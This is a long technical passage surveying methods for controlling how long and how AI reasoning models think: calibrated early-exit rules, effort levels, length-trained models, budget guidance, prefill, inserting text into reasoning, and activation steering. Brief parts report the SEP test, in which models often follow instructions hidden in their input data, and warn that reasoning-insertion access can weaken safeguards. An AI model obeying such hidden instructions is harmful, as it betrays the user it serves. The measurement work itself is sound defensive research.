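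Their explanation is that models are sometimes confident in a wrong answer they would have corrected later. A rule based on confidence needs a very strict threshold to keep such losses below 5%, and it then seldom stops the reasoning early.

They had more success with a small classifier that combined several signals, including the model's confidence, the stability of its answers and how often it wrote words like "wait". This saved 22.7% on average, barely more than the fixed limit, but the two methods differed much more on individual tests. With Qwen3-32B, the classifier saved 50.6% on GSM8K and the fixed limit 33.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the classifier saved 19.2% and the fixed limit 33.4%. The model gets many MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning, and stopping early on those doesn't lower its accuracy.

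A fixed limit also shortens the slowest responses more than the classifier does. In a test on MMLU-Pro with a smaller model, one response in ten took longer than 139 seconds with full reasoning. The fixed limit cut that threshold to 48 seconds, and the classifier cut it to 63.

A model may never become confident on a question it can't solve, so a confidence rule can let it use its whole budget. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second threshold that rises as the reasoning gets longer. If the model's confidence is below this threshold, the program gives up on the question. This saved little when three quarters of the questions were solvable, but clearly helped when half or fewer were.

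Trial answers also cost money if an API charges for sending the reasoning back each time. Dong and colleagues calculated the costs with each token sent back priced at a quarter of an output token. The classifier, which used up to 14 trial answers per question, saved nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B. The fixed limit, which needs only one forced answer, still saved 23.6%.

### Calibrating a stopping rule

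A threshold of 0.99 doesn't tell an operator how often stopping will change an answer. The operator can estimate that with held-out questions, meaning questions that played no part in designing the rule:

1. Draw $n$ questions at random from the kind that the system will receive.
2. Let the model finish its reasoning on each and record the answer.
3. Apply the stopping rule to the same reasoning and record the answer it gives.
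4. Count the questions on which the two answers differ, $k$, and compute the observed rate $\hat{R} = k/n$.

This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, only whether the two answers match.

The true rate, $R$, may be higher than the observed one, because the sample may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, limits how likely that is:

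$$\Pr(R \ge \hat{R} + t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of error that the operator will tolerate, and solving for $t$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose an operator fixes one threshold in advance, tests it on 1,000 questions, and finds that stopping changes 20 answers, or 2%. For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$, and the bound is

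$$0.02 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2000}} \approx 0.02 + 0.039 = 0.059.$$

The operator can be 95% confident that stopping changes no more than about 5.9% of answers.

That is nearly three times the observed rate, and most of the gap comes from the inequality, which must hold for any quantity between 0 and 1. Here each question either changes or doesn't, so $k$ follows a binomial distribution, and the operator can use that distribution directly. Dong and colleagues do this for lost questions. To test whether the true rate is above a target $\alpha$, they calculate the probability of a count of $k$ or lower if the rate were exactly $\alpha$. The rule passes if that probability is at most $\delta$. For 20 changes in 1,000 questions, this exact method gives an upper bound of about 2.9%.

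The choice of statistical method can determine whether early exit is usable. With a target of 5% and 1,000 questions, Hoeffding's inequality would allow at most 11 changed answers, while the exact test would allow 38. If no answers change, the exact test requires 59 questions, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, but Hoeffding's inequality requires 600. Dong and colleagues had between 99 and 660 calibration questions per task. When they replaced the exact test with Hoeffding's inequality, the classifier's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

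An operator who has the correct answers can count only the lost questions and ignore harmless changes, such as one wrong answer replacing another. Let $R_{\text{lost}}$ be the rate of lost questions. Stopping can also rescue a question, if the model had a right answer and would later have abandoned it. The fall in accuracy is therefore

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{stopped}} = R_{\text{lost}} - R_{\text{rescued}} \le R_{\text{lost}} \le R.$$

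The last step holds because any answer that goes from right to wrong has also changed. In the example, the operator would therefore know that accuracy falls by at most 5.9 percentage points (or 2.9 with the exact method) without having checked whether any answer was right.

### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the operator chose the threshold before looking at the results. An operator who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the one that saves the most tokens may simply pick one that got lucky on this sample. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. For the same 20 changes in 1,000 questions, the 95% bounds become:

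| Method | One threshold, fixed in advance | Chosen from 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Exact binomial | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Dong and colleagues use a less conservative correction. Before seeing any results, they order the thresholds from most cautious to most aggressive. They then test each one in turn at the full $\delta$ and stop at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. When they used a cruder correction similar to the one in the table, the classifier's average saving fell from 22.7% to 13.8%.

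Skipping the correction for sampling error is risky with small samples. Wang and colleagues calibrated stopping rules for Qwen3-8B on 40 random samples of 50 AIME questions each. When they chose thresholds by the observed error rate alone, the error rate on new questions exceeded the target in many of the runs. With the correction, it consistently stayed below the target.

A change in the questions is harder to deal with, because no calculation on the old sample can detect it. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one benchmark and used them on another, for 44 pairs. The fixed limit and the classifier each exceeded the 5% target in 18 pairs. In the worst case the fixed limit lost 50.8% of the questions. Most failures came from moving to questions that needed longer reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, for example, rules calibrated on GSM8K lost more than a fifth of the questions on MATH-500. Rules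 applied to questions that needed shorter reasoning were usually safe but saved far fewer tokens than they could have. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs.

Wang and colleagues report a more reassuring result. Errors stayed under the target when they moved rules between AIME and GPQA Diamond, possibly because both tests need long reasoning. When they moved rules from questions with short reasoning to questions with long reasoning, their lower threshold also had problems.

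Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average across all questions. If stopping changes 2% of all answers, it could be changing 20% of the answers to the hardest tenth of questions and none of the rest. An operator who cares about the hardest questions has to calibrate on them separately, with a large enough sample to pass the test.

The operator also can't tell from the stopped answers whether the rule still works, because the model never produces the answers it would have reached with more time. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers and comparing the results. A user who receives only the stopped answers can't make that comparison.

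## Asking for more or less reasoning: effort levels and token targets

A forced stop is a limit that software enforces regardless of what the model is doing. Developers who use a closed model mostly make requests instead, such as an effort level or a sentence in the prompt, and a request works only if the model has learned to follow it.

Anthropic treats Claude's older "budget_tokens" setting as a target, although the name suggests a limit. The API rejects any value below 1,024, and normally any value that isn't smaller than the output cap. It then writes the number into the prompt, so the number works as a request. If a developer sets a budget of 10,000 tokens and an output cap of 16,000, Claude may stop reasoning after 2,000 tokens or run past 10,000, but its total output cannot exceed 16,000.

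The effort levels that replaced the budget leave even more to the model. Claude now also decides whether to reason at all, whereas it reasoned on every request when it had a budget.

The open-weight model Qwen3 has both a request and an enforced setting for turning reasoning off. As Raschka explains, a user can add "/no_think" to a message, which the model learned to follow in training. Alternatively, the host can change a setting so that the software inserts an empty reasoning block and the model has to continue from there. (It may still reason in its answer, as models do after other forced stops.)

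### Training a model to hit a token target

Models don't naturally know what to do with "think for 1,000 tokens", but they can learn. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it further on maths problems with a method they call length-controlled policy optimisation. They added "Think for $N$ tokens." to each problem, with $N$ chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. Reinforcement learning then made high-reward responses more likely. The reward was

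$$r = \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|N - n|,$$

where $n$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ is 0.0003.

The value of $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy the model should trade for the right length. A correct answer earns 1, and each 1,000 tokens of error subtracts 0.3, so a correct answer that misses the target by 500 tokens earns 0.85. A wrong answer exactly on target earns 0. A correct answer therefore earns more than a wrong one on target even if it misses by up to 3,333 tokens, which rewards the model for missing the target when a problem needs more work.

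The team tested the trained model with targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens. On maths, the average length was within about 3% of the target. That makes the control sound more precise than it is, because long and short responses cancel out. Two responses of 500 and 1,500 tokens average exactly 1,000. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't let them cancel, was 18.4%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10.0%:

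| Test questions | Mean error, 700 steps | Root-mean-square error, 700 steps | Mean error, 1,200 steps | Root-mean-square error, 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| Science and law-school admission | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The model was trained to follow token targets only on maths problems, and it followed them less closely on other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, it missed long targets by the most, probably because those questions needed little reasoning. The extra training also slightly lowered accuracy at high token counts, so some of the flexibility it removed had been useful.

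One of the paper's examples shows that the model can get a wrong answer when it writes less. When asked for 512 tokens, it added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave an answer of about 625.6. When asked for 3,600, it did the sum correctly and reached the right answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in long responses as in short ones.

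Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats $N$ as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

$$\alpha(N-n) + 0.5,$$

held between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer exactly at the maximum earns 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens too long still earns 0.2. Even this "maximum" is a request, since the training only makes overruns less attractive. This version matched the accuracy of a comparable model trained without length targets, and often needed far fewer tokens than the version trained to hit $N$ exactly.

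A company has also used the method to train its own reasoning model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both rewards and five possible maximums, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### How effort levels are trained

An effort level doesn't specify a token count, so the model has to learn what a label like "low" means. Raschka describes two ways to teach it. A company can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each label with responses of a suitable length, or use reinforcement learning with a per-token penalty that depends on the label. It can also combine the two.

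He suggests that Thinking Machines did something like the second with Inkling, an open-weight model whose effort setting is a number between 0 and 1. The company hasn't published the formula, but a simple version would be

$$r = \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) - \lambda(e)\,n,$$

where $e$ is the effort level in the prompt and $\lambda(e)$ is the price of a token at that level.

Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%, a gain of 0.1. The model should continue if the penalty for those tokens is 0.02, at high effort, but stop if it is 0.2, at low effort. On an easy question, where the chance is already 99%, it should stop at either level. A model trained this way learns how much accuracy must improve to justify more tokens, so the number it uses depends on the question. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this pattern in Claude, which at low effort still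 thinks about difficult problems but may skip thinking on simple ones.

Companies have implemented this basic idea in quite different ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different effort modes, each with its own length penalty and context window, before combining specialists into one model. The highest mode also adds an instruction to the prompt that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka points out that the same sentence wouldn't have the same effect on a model without that training. DeepSeek has since moved to a finer scale. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the prompt template for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which contains the line "Reasoning Effort: 75" and gives the range as 1 to 100.

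Moonshot penalized long responses more harshly when training Kimi K3. According to Raschka, it gave each training problem a token budget, and on simple tasks with checkable answers, any response over the budget scored −1, so a correct answer that went over scored worse than a wrong one that didn't. This penalty applies only in training. In use, the effort level is an instruction in the prompt, and nothing stops the model if it writes too much.

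NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium effort level partly on responses that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote at medium effort. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the effort levels in gpt-oss. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers an open recipe for similar modes.

Each company defines its effort levels through its own training, so a reader can infer little about "high" on one model from "high" on another. Thinking Machines' *thinking effort* guide warns that even for a single model, named presets may correspond to different numbers depending on which style of API the developer uses.

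### Lower effort compared with a forced stop

A developer who needs a quick answer could ask for low effort, or ask for high effort and cut the reasoning off at the length low effort would have used. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared these options in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, testing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They let the model finish at low or medium effort and measured the length of its reasoning. They then cut its high-effort reasoning on the same question to that length and recorded the answer the model favoured at that point.

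The finished reasoning gave the correct answer 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more often. In a separate comparison at 512 tokens, lower effort had an advantage mostly because more of its runs had already finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were smaller and sometimes favored higher effort. Lower effort seems to make these models give an answer sooner, but it doesn't clearly make each token of reasoning more useful. High-effort runs could still reach higher accuracy when the team let them finish.

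Aggarwal and Welleck found a similar advantage for requests. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, their model scored 20 to 25 points higher than a model under budget forcing. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they applied budget forcing to a model trained to reason at much greater length, which was probably still far from an answer at 512 tokens.

Operators can also combine requests with limits. Nemotron's chat software prompts the model to finish reasoning near a chosen token count and closes the reasoning block itself if the model doesn't. NVIDIA trained the model for this on examples whose reasoning was cut at random points but whose original final answers were kept, so it learned to answer from unfinished reasoning. An operator can set the limit slightly above the requested length so that it affects only responses that overrun.

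### Budget guidance

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, shortened a model's reasoning without retraining the model or cutting the reasoning off. They trained a small second model to predict how many reasoning tokens remain, and used its predictions during decoding to favour tokens likely to lead to a timely finish.

Let $B$ be the budget, $t$ the number of tokens used so far and $L_t$ the number still to come. For each candidate token $y$, the loop calculates

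$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y)\,\Pr(L_t \le B - t \mid y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the main model's own probability for the token. The second factor is the predicted chance that the reasoning will fit within the budget if that token comes next. The loop then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has 200 tokens left and is about to begin a paragraph with either "Wait" (probability 0.6) or "So" (0.4). The predictor gives a 10% chance of finishing in time after "Wait" and a 60% chance after "So". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.06 and 0.24, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. "So" is now four times as likely as "Wait", though either word could still be sampled.

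The predictor outputs only two numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because predicting a full range of lengths for each one would be slow. The two numbers define a Gamma distribution over the logarithm of the remaining length. The loop also saves time by making the adjustment only at the start of each paragraph. The whole process adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

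The team compared this with budget forcing, using budgets of about half the normal reasoning length and matching the average number of tokens roughly. Each cell gives accuracy, with average reasoning tokens in brackets:

| Model and test | Budget forcing | Budget guidance | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion: MATH500 | 86.0% (1,547) | 88.2% (1,329) | 91.6% (2,598) |
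| The same: OlympiadBench | 47.1% (1,844) | 54.2% (1,755) | 56.9% (3,960) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion: MATH500 | 86.4% (1,525) | 90.0% (1,288) | 93.2% (2,226) |
| The same: OlympiadBench | 50.7% (1,797) | 57.8% (1,820) | 61.9% (3,435) |
| Qwen3-8B: MATH500 | 90.2% (2,545) | 93.0% (2,062) | 96.2% (4,613) |
| The same: OlympiadBench | 61.6% (3,712) | 65.6% (3,639) | 71.7% (9,424) |

Guidance also scored higher on the two other maths tests with all three models. One large gap, 33.3% against 16.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, amounts to 10 problems against 5 in a single run. The consistent results across 12 comparisons are stronger evidence than any one comparison.

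The predictor was trained only on maths, but it also helped the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy was 49.0% with guidance and 39.9% with forcing. Full reasoning reached 49.1% but used more than three times as many tokens. On programming problems, guidance scored only 0.6 points higher than forcing.

Budget guidance doesn't fully fit either category. The model doesn't need to understand the budget, or even have it in its prompt, because software changes the probabilities directly. But no software stops the reasoning when the budget runs out, and up to 25% of responses on MATH500 exceeded it. An operator who needs a guarantee still has to add a limit. The predictor reads the model's internal values at each adjustment, so only a provider or a host of an open-weight model can use this method.

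### Asking in plain language

Anyone who can type a message can ask for less reasoning. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a user's message to discourage Claude from thinking on that turn. Unlike changing the effort level, adding a sentence at the end of the newest message keeps the stored work on earlier text intact. But Anthropic recommends trying the effort level first, and warns that the sentence's effect can depend on its exact wording.

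Asking for a specific number of tokens can fail almost completely. Carlon and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B to reason concisely within a stated token limit, which they raised from 512 to 16,384. On GPQA Diamond, the median reasoning length was 3,740 tokens at the lowest limit, about seven times that limit, and 3,925 tokens at the highest.

The share of responses within the limit rose from 1.9% to 99.2% over the same range because the limit increased while the model kept writing about as much as before. Testing only the highest limit could therefore make the model seem almost perfectly obedient. To test obedience, an evaluator has to request a length that the model wouldn't have chosen anyway.

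The prompt shortened the typical response by 12% to 17% compared with no instruction, but the number in it hardly mattered. The L1 model matched requested lengths much more closely because it was trained on thousands of problems with stated lengths.

A request without a number worked better for Qwen3-14B. When the team asked it to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early, the median length on MMLU-Pro fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. When they stopped the reasoning at 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5% with this instruction and 59.7% without it. By then, the model had finished with a correct answer in 31.9% of runs with the instruction and 18.2% without it. There was also a gain of 2.7 points among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, so the instruction probably led to some useful reasoning happening earlier. When they stopped the reasoning at 2,048 tokens, the overall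 gain was 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

### Budgets for agents

An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, may make dozens of requests before it finishes, and neither the cap on each request nor the effort level gives it a total for the whole task. Anthropic's task budgets for agents show the model its remaining budget as it works, so it can skip less important steps or wrap up. The model can still exceed the budget unless the harness also ends the task when the budget reaches zero.

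A model may not make good use of knowing when it will be stopped. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B in advance when they would stop it, and found that announcing the right stopping point rather than a wrong one changed accuracy by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 0.8). They gave this notice only once, before the reasoning began, and the model had no count of the tokens it had used. A running count might help more, particularly if the model had practised with one in training.

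Effort levels also affect what an agent does. Anthropic says that at lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine operations and act without first explaining its plan. A developer who lowers the effort to reduce reasoning may therefore also get fewer searches or checks of the finished work.

Anthropic describes the levels in words, without a compliance rate or an expected number of tokens for each. It says that Claude Opus 4.7 respects them more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, but gives no figures. A developer can measure the effect by comparing batches of questions at different levels, as with the phrase "think longer", but would have to repeat the comparison for each new model because the same label may correspond to a different amount of work.

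## Inserting text into the reasoning and steering internal values

Caps, effort levels and token targets change how long a model reasons but don't specify the content, so two 1,000-token stretches of reasoning can pursue different ideas and reach different answers. Someone with enough access can also influence the content, either by inserting text into the reasoning or by changing the numbers inside the model that determine its words. Inserting even a single word can also make the reasoning much shorter.

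### Prefill

A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from it as if it had generated the text itself. A developer who wants a list in JSON, a format that other programs can read, can prefill the opening bracket, which makes the rest of the list the most likely continuation. The prefilled text is certain to appear, but the rest still depends on the model's probabilities.

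A host can prefill the reasoning as well as the answer. Ma and colleagues did this when they used a dummy reasoning block to make a model skip its reasoning. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, got a similar effect from one word. They compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest MATH500 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The shortest consistently began with words like "To" or "First", and the longest with words like "Okay" or "Alright".

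The team then prefilled "To" at the start of the reasoning. Averaged over four tests, the model used 5.4 times fewer tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family used 3.3 times fewer. The models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy, respectively, so the method is poorly suited to hard problems. The researchers don't know why the word works. Perhaps text that opens with "To determine" usually goes straight to a solution, while text that opens with "Okay" tends to ramble first.

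A host can always use prefill, but some providers have withdrawn it from their products.

### Inserting text during the reasoning

A prefill acts once, before the model has written anything. Whoever controls the decoding loop can also insert text later, in response to what the model writes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The operator chooses a set of trigger strings $S$ and a sentence $v$ to insert. At each step, the loop checks whether the reasoning so far, $r$, ends with a trigger:

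$$r \leftarrow \begin{cases} [r, v] & \text{if } r \text{ ends with a string in } S \\ [r, \text{next token}] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The square brackets mean that the second item follows the first. If the trigger is the marker that opens the reasoning, the sentence goes in at the start. If it is a word such as "wait", the sentence goes in wherever the model writes that word.

In one example, a user asks for an itinerary without commas, and the loop begins the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The researchers tested such reminders on IFEval, a set of 500 prompts whose rules a program can check. A response passes only if it follows every rule in its prompt. The reminders raised the pass rate by 5.7, 5.0 and 6.7 percentage points for distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B, another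 open-weight reasoning model.

Much of that gain probably came from repeating the rule, regardless of where it was repeated. For the 32-billion-parameter model, inserting text into the reasoning was only 1.9 points better than putting a reminder in the prompt, which any user could type.

Placement mattered more when the prompt contained a competing instruction. The SEP test hides an unrelated instruction in the data that a model has to work on and measures how often the model ignores it. The same 32-billion-parameter model ignored 34.8% of these instructions with an ordinary prompt, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with the reminder in its reasoning, and 66.4% with both. Its performance on the main task barely changed, but even with both reminders it still followed about a third of the hidden instructions.

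The researchers suggest that a model pays more attention to its own reasoning than to the prompt while reasoning. In tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, insertions worked best at the start of the reasoning, possibly because a line of thought becomes harder to redirect as it grows. Writing the reminder as "you should" instead of "I should" made little difference. So in the corrections that Wu and colleagues tested, the first-person voice may have mattered less than the claim that the model had verified them.

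The paper warns that the same access can weaken a model's safeguards, and advises providers to weigh that risk before offering it publicly.

An insertion can also be as small as the first word of each step. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model choose only those words while a smaller model wrote everything else. The larger model's words made up 2.9% of the output and raised average accuracy by 6.2%. The team then built a version that doesn't need the larger model during use. It pauses at each blank line, tries several openings such as "Wait", "So" and "Then", and favours those that two small predictors rate as most likely to lead to a correct and short solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 3.5 points over four tests and shortened responses by 22.6%. Choosing the openings at random lowered accuracy by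 4.3 points, so the benefit came from the choice of words rather than the interruption.

### Pausing for outside feedback

The inserted text can also respond to the reasoning itself. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, built a system called Think-with-Me, which lets a person or a second model comment while the first model works:

1. The model reasons until it writes a trigger word such as "wait", and the loop pauses.
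2. The evaluator reads the question and the reasoning so far. It checks whether the steps are sound and whether they have reached a final answer.
3. The evaluator writes feedback telling the model to continue, stop, change direction or repair a step.
4. The loop adds the feedback between two tags, and the model resumes.
5. The cycle repeats until the model ends its reasoning. If it hasn't done so after ten rounds of feedback, the loop inserts the end-of-thinking marker.

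The reasoning model was the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and the evaluator was usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger chat model. On AIME 2024, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 73.9% with feedback. The evaluator alone scored only 16.7% on these problems, so it can't simply have been supplying the solutions.

However, the team had first used reinforcement learning to teach the reasoning model to act on feedback. When they gave the same kind of feedback to the untrained model, it scored 33.8%, about six points worse than with no feedback at all. A model trained with a length penalty but given no feedback reached 45.7%. The large gain therefore needed both parts, and a host who added an evaluator to an ordinary model might well make it worse at competition maths. (On science and programming questions, the untrained model did improve with feedback.)

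The size of the savings is also unclear. The paper's abstract reports that Think-with-Me used 81% fewer reasoning tokens than QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, but the figures in its tables imply a saving of either 71% or 51%. QwQ-32B is listed at 4,053 tokens, and Think-with-Me at 1,183 in some tables and 1,998 in others. These counts include the feedback but not the computation used by the 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning before each comment. That evaluator took about 22 seconds per problem, compared with 37 seconds for the reasoning model.

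People can give the feedback in place of the evaluator model. In a smaller comparison on AIME 2024, the model scored 61.6% with feedback from human volunteers and 65.6% with the evaluator's. The volunteers wrote about 47 tokens per problem, compared with the evaluator's 389, and took 27 seconds.

### How models respond to bad insertions

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted mostly unhelpful text into models' reasoning. They collected reasoning from nine open-weight models on 600 maths problems that every model had solved. They cut each piece of reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue from there eight times. They counted a recovery if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

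| Change to the reasoning | Median change in length across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase everything so far | −37% |
| Scatter random characters through the last step | +18% |
| Replace the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Insert an invented mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replace the last step with the start of reasoning about another topic | +35% |

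The medians are more informative than the averages here. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote four to seven times as much after every change, even when the change was a correct step, so its extra length had little to do with repairing damage.

Most models recovered nearly every time, though smaller models recovered less often and early changes did more harm. After changes made 30% of the way through the reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65.3% of cases, an 8-billion-parameter model in 94.0% and QwQ-32B in 99.3%. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, while the smallest model recovered in 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

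One problem was to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) When the team inserted a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote that the passage was unrelated to the problem and resumed solving it. When they inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, the model checked the rule against the problem and rejected it.

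Expressions of doubt seem to help with this. They became more frequent after most of the changes and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. Paraphrased text, however, contained fewer of them, and the model continued in the more confident style. It expressed doubt in 7.6% of its later sentences, compared with 15.3% in unaltered reasoning. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it left the meaning intact.

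These recovery rates are probably higher than a host would see in practice, because every model had already solved every problem and could check an inserted error against the question. A false statement about something outside the question would be harder to catch. Doubt can also hurt the operator, since many of the models that Wu and colleagues tested rejected true corrections. An operator can therefore guarantee that inserted text appears in the reasoning, but a capable model may still reject it. The reminders about commas were easier for models to accept because they repeated a request the user had already made.

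### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's behaviour without adding any words. As a model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list. The last hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state at one or more layers:

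$$h^l \leftarrow h^l + \alpha v^l.$$

Here $h^l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $v^l$ is the steering vector for that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. In a made-up example with only three numbers per vector, a hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), a steering vector of (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) and a strength of 4 give a new hidden state of (4, −0.2, 0.1). A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

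The difficult part is finding a vector that corresponds to the behaviour. To find one for fast and slow reasoning, Lin and colleagues collected a short and a long response to each of several thousand maths problems and kept only the pairs in which both answers were right. They fed the opening steps of each response to the model, recorded the hidden states at the end of those steps, and calculated the difference within each pair. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction that best accounted for the differences. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the short style and a negative one towards the long style.

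They applied the vector at every token, in several of the later layers, and tested four models on maths, science and programming. The table shows the average change across four tests, with length as a percentage of the model's normal response and accuracy in points:

| Model | $\alpha = -4$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | length +21%, accuracy +1.7 | −15%, −1.1 | −60%, −11.2 |
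| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion | +32%, +2.0 | −26%, −3.3 | −82%, −24.9 |
| QwQ-32B | +10%, +1.1 | −11%, −0.2 | −24%, −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +8%, +1.2 | −6%, −1.4 | −19%, −3.1 |

Slowing the models down raised their average accuracy slightly in all four cases, whereas repeatedly appending "Wait" mostly left it the same or slightly lower. Speeding them up lowered accuracy, but less than stopping them outright. At the four positive steering strengths the team tried, steered models scored 8 to 11 points higher on average than models forced to answer at a similar length, probably because the steered models had finished a solution.

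Steering is a crude way to control length, though. A strength of 16 shortened one model's responses by 19% and another's by 82%. Operators can't convert the strength directly into a number of tokens, so they have to measure its effect separately for each model and kind of task. A version that adjusted the strength to the apparent difficulty of each step raised accuracy by 1.3 points while using 8.6% fewer tokens.

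### Triggering reasoning through one internal feature

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a narrower kind of steering to start step-by-step reasoning in models that would otherwise answer at once. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to stand for something more specific than the raw numbers in the hidden state do.

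The team gave each model 1,000 grade-school maths questions twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They looked for features whose activity differed most between the two, tested them one at a time, and selected those that improved the answers. They then asked for direct answers to new questions and boosted a selected feature only while the model generated its first token.

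The boost was often enough to make the model reason. LLaMA-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 88.8%, and its average response grew from 12 tokens to 53. Prompting it to reason step by step raised accuracy further, to 96.1%, but took 268 tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the boost raised accuracy from 34.5% to 60.0% even though the prompt contained the tag for disabling thinking. An ordinary steering vector made almost no difference to that model.

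The boost gave little or no benefit on GPQA Diamond, where ordinary step-by-step prompting usually lowered accuracy too. He et al. take this to mean that the questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. A length cap may also partly explain the result, because Qwen3-4B's step-by-step responses on the benchmark averaged 510 tokens with little variation, as if most had been cut off at 512.

Both kinds of steering require access to the model's internals, first to record hidden states and find the vector or feature, and then to change those states during generation. An API that returns only text allows neither. Anyone hosting an open-weight model can do both, and Lin and colleagues built their method on vLLM. Developers using a closed model can steer it this way only if the provider builds the control, and they would then have to trust that it works as labeled.

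### Is altered reasoning still a useful record?

People read a model's reasoning partly to learn how it reached its answer. One objection to inserting text is that it makes the reasoning a worse record of this. The objection is right for unmarked insertions, because a reader would take the sentence about commas for the model's own plan.

The inserted words themselves are easy to deal with because the loop can mark every token it adds, as Think-with-Me does with its tags. The tags also seem to help the model, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 was 73.9% with them and 57.9% without.

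The text after an insertion is harder to interpret because the model wrote it partly in reaction to someone else's words. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, most insertions were followed by a brief burst of doubt, but the confident style of a paraphrase lasted. A reader therefore can't delete the marked words and assume the model would have written the rest anyway.

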